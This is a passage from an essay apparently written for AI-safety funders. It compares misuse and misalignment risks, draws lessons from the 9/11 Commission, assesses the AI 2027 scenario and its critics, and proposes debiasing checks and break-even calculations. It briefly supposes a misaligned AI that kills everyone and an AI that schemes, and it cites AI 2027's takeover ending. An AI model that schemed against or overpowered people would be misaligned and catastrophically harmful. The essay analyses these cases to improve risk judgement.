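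Developers have become more cautious since the trial. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

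A company may treat a model as dangerous and add safeguards because it can't rule the danger out or because it fears the blame for missing one, so these decisions don't measure how likely an attack is. But if its estimate is right, the main uncertainty has shifted from whether AI can give useful help to whether anyone who wants such a weapon can get past the safeguards, obtain the materials and do the practical work.

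After the trial, funders who had expected mid-2025 chatbots to turn many novices into weapon makers should have lowered their estimates. The trial gave much less reason to change estimates of the risk involving trained scientists or the models of 2027. The usual bioweapon story, in which a chatbot helps an untrained terrorist, may be exaggerated, while a less familiar version remains a serious danger.

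### When the worst cases dominate

The top level of the experts' scale runs from a million deaths to human extinction, so an attack that killed two million people would get the same rating as a misaligned system that killed everyone. This range is too wide for a funder who cares about total deaths, because when harm is heavy-tailed, the largest events can kill more people than all the others combined.

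Suppose every catastrophe caused by weapons or cyberattacks kills two million people. At the experts' 21% chance of such a catastrophe, the expected death toll over five years is 420,000. Suppose catastrophes from misalignment, which have a 17% chance, usually kill two million people as well, but a few kill all eight billion people alive. Misalignment then has the higher expected death toll if more than about one in 17,000 of its catastrophes kills everyone. If one in 100 does, its expected death toll is more than 30 times as high.

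Nobody can tell a one-in-17,000 chance from a one-in-100 chance by looking at past incidents or surveying experts. An engineered pandemic might also kill far more than two million people, and the same small chance of extinction would then put misuse ahead. Ranking misuse and misalignment by their worst outcomes therefore depends almost entirely on judgments about unprecedented events. Both make vivid stories, so a funder can be misled in either direction.

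A mundane failure is less likely to cause harm on this scale. A faulty hospital tool can kill many people over the years, but only patients of the hospitals that use it, and someone can switch it off. The critics' case is weakest for the worst outcomes, unless small failures can add up to irreversible harm. That might happen if a society handed most of its important decisions to unreliable systems, though it is hard to say how likely this is.

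Competition between developers could make both of the vivid dangers worse. A company rushing to release a model before its rivals may not leave enough time to test its safeguards against terrorists or to find out whether the model is misaligned. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that such competition would contribute to a catastrophe, and thought practical measures could reduce that to 7%, the largest proportional fall in the table. Competition itself involves no malicious actor and no single moment of disaster, and a tally of accidents and misuse would probably record only the event it contributed to.

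## How can funders use vivid scenarios without being misled?

Funders who look only at past harm, to avoid being swayed by dramatic stories, can underestimate a threat. Some American officials did something like this before September 2001, when al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks, quotes a note by Richard Clarke, then the White House's counterterrorism chief. He wrote that one school of thought in the government saw al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, the group would have needed more than two centuries to kill as many people as it killed on September 11.

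A few months before the September 11 attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism as a response to "catastrophic" attacks, because these accounted for neither most of the terrorism the United States was likely to face nor most of its costs. Critics of AI safety spending now make much the same argument. He had described past terrorism fairly, but a single attack made his description a terrible basis for predicting what came next.

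### Working a scenario through

The Commission's executive summary, which OnTheIssues quotes, says the government's most important failure was one of imagination. Yet several officials had imagined a suicide hijacking. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed it as a possibility, but judged it unlikely because it would give hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

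Nobody worked through the idea of a suicide hijacking. The 9/11 Commission believes that a "red team", a group of analysts who plan an attack from the enemy's side, would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. The agencies could then have watched flight schools. In August 2001 the FBI arrested a suspicious student from a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings they gave. A serious study of suicide hijackings could also have led airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors, which later proved a very cheap way to save lives.

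The Commission acknowledges that it had the benefit of hindsight. Clarke told it that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of reported threats. Nobody could have studied them all in such detail. The Commission's finding is a good argument for working through scenarios, but it doesn't help a funder decide which ones to choose.

Funders who worry about an AI catastrophe have even less evidence to work with, because none has happened. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recommends that AI companies write a variety of scenarios and examine the risks in each. It also warns companies not to treat these scenarios as predictions, because there is little evidence that they come true.

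### The example of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known AI scenario of recent years. It describes almost month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI wipes out humanity.

The team said they wrote in such detail because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and because describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions also let people check years later who was right. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the roles of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

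The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how writing a detailed story exposed a missing step. While writing a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the team realised that each country would need a way to verify the other's compliance, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed their real policy priorities. An abstract call for an international agreement could easily have hidden the problem.

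The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, argued that the scenario used storytelling where it should have used forecasting. He compared it to the Linda problem, in which added detail makes a description seem more probable, and complained that the team gave no probabilities for its main steps and did not seriously analyse alternatives. To show how quickly a chain of events becomes unlikely, he supposed that the story needed eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight happening would be about 1 in 26 billion.

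That figure depends heavily on the 5%, which Marcus made up and considered generous. If each development had a 50% chance, the chance of all eight would be 0.4%, and at 80% each it would be 17%. The developments also aren't independent, since an AI that was very good at AI research would make several of the later ones more likely. And a similar disaster could happen in other ways, so a funder needs to estimate the likelihood of the broader danger rather than of this exact plot.

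People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment with two bets. One paid for drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. The other paid for drawing at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. People consistently preferred the first bet. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* could overestimate the chance that its plot will happen and underestimate the chance of losing control of AI in one of many other ways.

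Marcus also thought the scenario moved too fast, probably by years if not decades. Progress has been much closer to the scenario than he expected. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. By November, progress had sped up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an outside evaluator's estimate for Anthropic to calculate that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

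This supports the scenario's forecast of speed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would turn against people. *AI 2027* also has a hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues more generally that a coherent story is not evidence, because someone can always write another with a different ending.

The scenario's writers warn that writing a story can make its author more confident while leaving gaps in the plot unexplained, and that describing a future in great detail can make it seem too likely. Probabilities are also awkward to put into a story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-writers, described the scenario as roughly "80th percentile fast", meaning that he thought there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. A reader who saw only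 the title could have mistaken the scenario for the team's average forecast.

### Six checks

A funder who wants the benefits of a vivid scenario without the bias could take these steps:

1. Pair each dramatic scenario with a mundane one described in equal detail.
2. Estimate the probability, the loss and the benefit of research separately.
3. Check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios add up to no more than one.
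4. Compare the estimates with how often similar things have happened.
5. Describe the same harm without the attacker and see whether the ranking changes.
6. Favour work that would help in many scenarios.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Most of it comes from experiments on the errors the steps are meant to prevent, which is weaker than evidence that funders who take these steps make better grants.

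Pairing misuse and accident scenarios of equal detail should cancel out some of the bias, because detail can raise the estimate for either danger. In the 1982 forecasting experiment, adding a cause raised one estimate 3.4-fold and another 1.6-fold. If a funder overrated misuse by the first factor and accidents by the second, the excess harm in the first worked example would be about 7%, instead of the 19% from overrating misuse alone. Some error would remain because detail raises some estimates more than others.

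A mundane failure can be hard to turn into a story because it may have many unremarkable causes. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method, in which analysts start with the harm and repeatedly ask why it happened. In the sepsis case, a funder might ask why the software missed patients, why the staff didn't notice, and why nobody independent had tested it. The answers would form a story as concrete as a terrorist's plan.

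**Separating the estimates.** In the water-shortage experiment, people who believed the damage was intentional overstated its cost. A funder could ask one person to estimate the cost without knowing the cause, another to estimate the probability, and a third to judge how much the research would help. This would stop one strong impression from raising all three figures, but it wouldn't correct a figure that was already wrong, like the options traders' inflated probabilities. The estimators would also have to confer eventually, because an attacker who adapts to a defence changes both the likely loss and the value of the research.

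**Adding up the probabilities.** Suppose a funder gives probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% to three accounts of how the first AI disaster to kill 1,000 people will happen. Only one disaster can be the first, so the total of 120% is too high. Political specialists made the same mistake in Philip Tetlock's exercises. The total shows that at least one of the probabilities is too high, but not which one. Dividing each by 1.2 brings the total to 100%, but leaves no room for a different kind of disaster, or for none at all. It also keeps the ratios between the three the same, so it would not correct a bias towards one of them. The check doesn't apply to scenarios that could all happen, such as a cyberattack and a wave of bad medical advice.

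Funders can also check that they haven't judged a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. There is direct evidence that consulting other people reduces this error. Davies and Roy-Stang report that in a repeat of the Linda experiment, 58% of people made the error when working alone without a reward, compared with 34% after consulting one other person and 17% after consulting two. Small rewards for accuracy reduced it to 33%, but made little difference in the older experiment with dice. At Coefficient Giving, where two people can usually approve a grant, asking a third person to check the probabilities could be worth the delay.

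**Using base rates.** A base rate is how often something happens among similar cases. People often give base rates too little weight, but Davies and Roy-Stang cite experiments in which people judged probabilities better after seeing them in a graph or drawing samples. Graphs and samples help only when a base rate exists. For mundane failures, funders can get one from a study like that of the sepsis model. For an AI catastrophe, they may have to use rates for parts of the scenario, such as how often groups that wanted a biological weapon managed to make one.

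Base rates may be most useful for estimating the benefit of research, because funders are tempted to take that estimate from the applicant's proposal. Many defences against altered images have failed, so anyone offering a new one should have to explain why it would do better.

The past can also mislead people when conditions are changing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The forecasts were about what AI can do, not how much harm it causes, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a low base rate alone.

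Funders can test a vivid scenario by removing the attacker. Suppose hackers use AI to cut off power to two million homes for a week. The funder can ask how much harm the same blackout would do if a faulty update caused it. For an engineered germ, the comparison could be an accidental leak from a laboratory. If the attack still ranks higher, the funder should write down why. An attacker might choose the coldest week of the year or strike again after engineers restored the power. Those are good reasons to raise the estimated loss, but the fact that an attack feels worse is not. The same test works for a misaligned AI if the funder replaces its scheming with an ordinary bug.

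Writing out the reasons may matter more than knowing about the bias. Davies and Roy-Stang discuss anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Warning people about anchoring does not work, but training them to think of reasons the number might be irrelevant does. The same training could reduce bias about attackers, though that is a different kind of error.

**Planning for several scenarios.** Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five contrasting scenarios, from a new AI slump to explosive acceleration. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, suggests testing policies against all five to find ones that hold up. The *AI 2027* team also recommends policies that would work in many plausible futures.

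Suppose there are five possible futures, each with a 20% chance. One project would prevent $100 million of harm in one of them and nothing in the others, an average of $20 million. Another would prevent $30 million in all five. The broad project is better, but if a gripping story led the funder to give the first project's future a 40% chance, the narrow project would look better, at $40 million. The broad project is worth $30 million whatever the funder believes about the five futures, so vivid stories can't distort its value. A narrow project can still be the better choice if it prevents enough harm. At $200 million, this one would average $40 million even at the true probability.

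### Two programmes for $20 million

A funder has $20 million and two proposals. One programme would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted attack that would do $100 billion of damage, cutting its probability by 5% of its current level for one year. The other would prevent 10% of a type of software failure that costs $2 million each time. By the break-even formula used for security spending, the first pays for itself if the yearly chance of the attack is above

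$20 million / ($100 billion × 0.05) = 0.4%

and the second pays for itself if there are more than

$20 million / ($2 million × 0.10) = 100 failures a year

A funder who can afford only one programme also has to compare the two. The last column shows how many failures a year would make the second programme as valuable as the first.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Harm prevented by the attack programme | Equivalent number of failures |
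|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10m | 50 |
| 0.4% | $20m | 100 |
| 1% | $50m | 250 |
| 4% | $200m | 1,000 |

A funder who expects 500 failures a year should prefer the attack programme only if the chance of the attack is above 2%. The funder can then ask what evidence there is for 2%, which is easier to discuss than which threat is more frightening. The count of failures needs the same scrutiny, because a funder who knows of 50 may be missing hundreds that nobody reported.

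The table also shows how a vivid scenario could mislead a funder. If the true chance is 0.2%, the attack programme prevents only $10 million of harm. A scenario that raised the funder's estimate 3.4-fold, to 0.68%, would make the programme seem to prevent $34 million.

So far the 5% has been a known number, but a funder may be much less sure of it than of the probability. Suppose advisers agree that the chance of the attack is between 0.5% and 2%, but think the research might cut it by anything from 0.1% to 5%. The programme would then prevent this much harm:

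| Yearly chance of the attack | Research cuts it by 0.1% | By 1% | By 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.5m | $5m | $25m |
| 1% | $1m | $10m | $50m |
| 2% | $2m | $20m | $100m |

The programme is worth its cost at every probability in the table if the research works well, and at none of them if it barely works. Arguing about terrorists would therefore not bring the advisers any closer to a decision.

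A small pilot might help more. Suppose the chance of the attack is 1%, and the research is equally likely to cut that chance by 5% or to achieve nothing. Paying for the whole programme would prevent $25 million of harm on average, a net gain of $5 million. If a $2 million pilot could first show whether the research works, the funder would go ahead only if it did, which would be half the time. The average net gain would then be $13 million after paying for the pilot.

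Now suppose the funder knows that the research cuts the risk by 5%, but the chance of the attack is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The programme would prevent either $25 million or $75 million of harm. It is worth funding in both cases, so a study that revealed the true probability would not change the decision. The study could still be useful if the funder had to choose between this programme and the one on software failures.

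### The objection of false precision

Critics of such calculations can object that nobody knows whether the chance of an unprecedented attack is 0.4% or 4%, and that writing down a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Marcus's 1 in 26 billion shows how easily a made-up input can produce an impressive result. Such a number may also influence everyone who sees it. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, even experts adjust too little from a first estimate, and the effect is stronger for risky and complex subjects.

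Koessler and Schuett agree that catastrophic AI risks are especially hard to quantify, and they mostly recommend methods that don't need numbers. But they think people should at least try to quantify these risks, because numbers make concerns concrete and make risks easier to compare. A funder who refuses to give a probability still has to decide whether to choose the attack programme. If they choose it because it is worth the money, they are implicitly judging the chance to be above 0.4%, given the other assumptions.

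The break-even figure is also a weaker claim than a forecast, because it is the probability at which the programme would be worth its cost, not an estimate of the actual probability. Advisers can reduce anchoring by writing down their own ranges before they see anyone else's. If they also record their reasons, they can check those reasons later, as the AI Futures Project did with its predictions. Davies and Roy-Stang cite laboratory evidence that showing people their original reasoning makes them less likely to believe they knew the outcome all along.

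The objection is strongest when the honest range of estimates is very wide. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of the attack at 0.01% and another at 10%, the programme is worth between $500,000 and $500 million, and the funder can't decide by arithmetic whether to fund it. The funder then has to consider other questions, such as whether the work would be useful against other dangers or whether a cheap pilot could show that it works.
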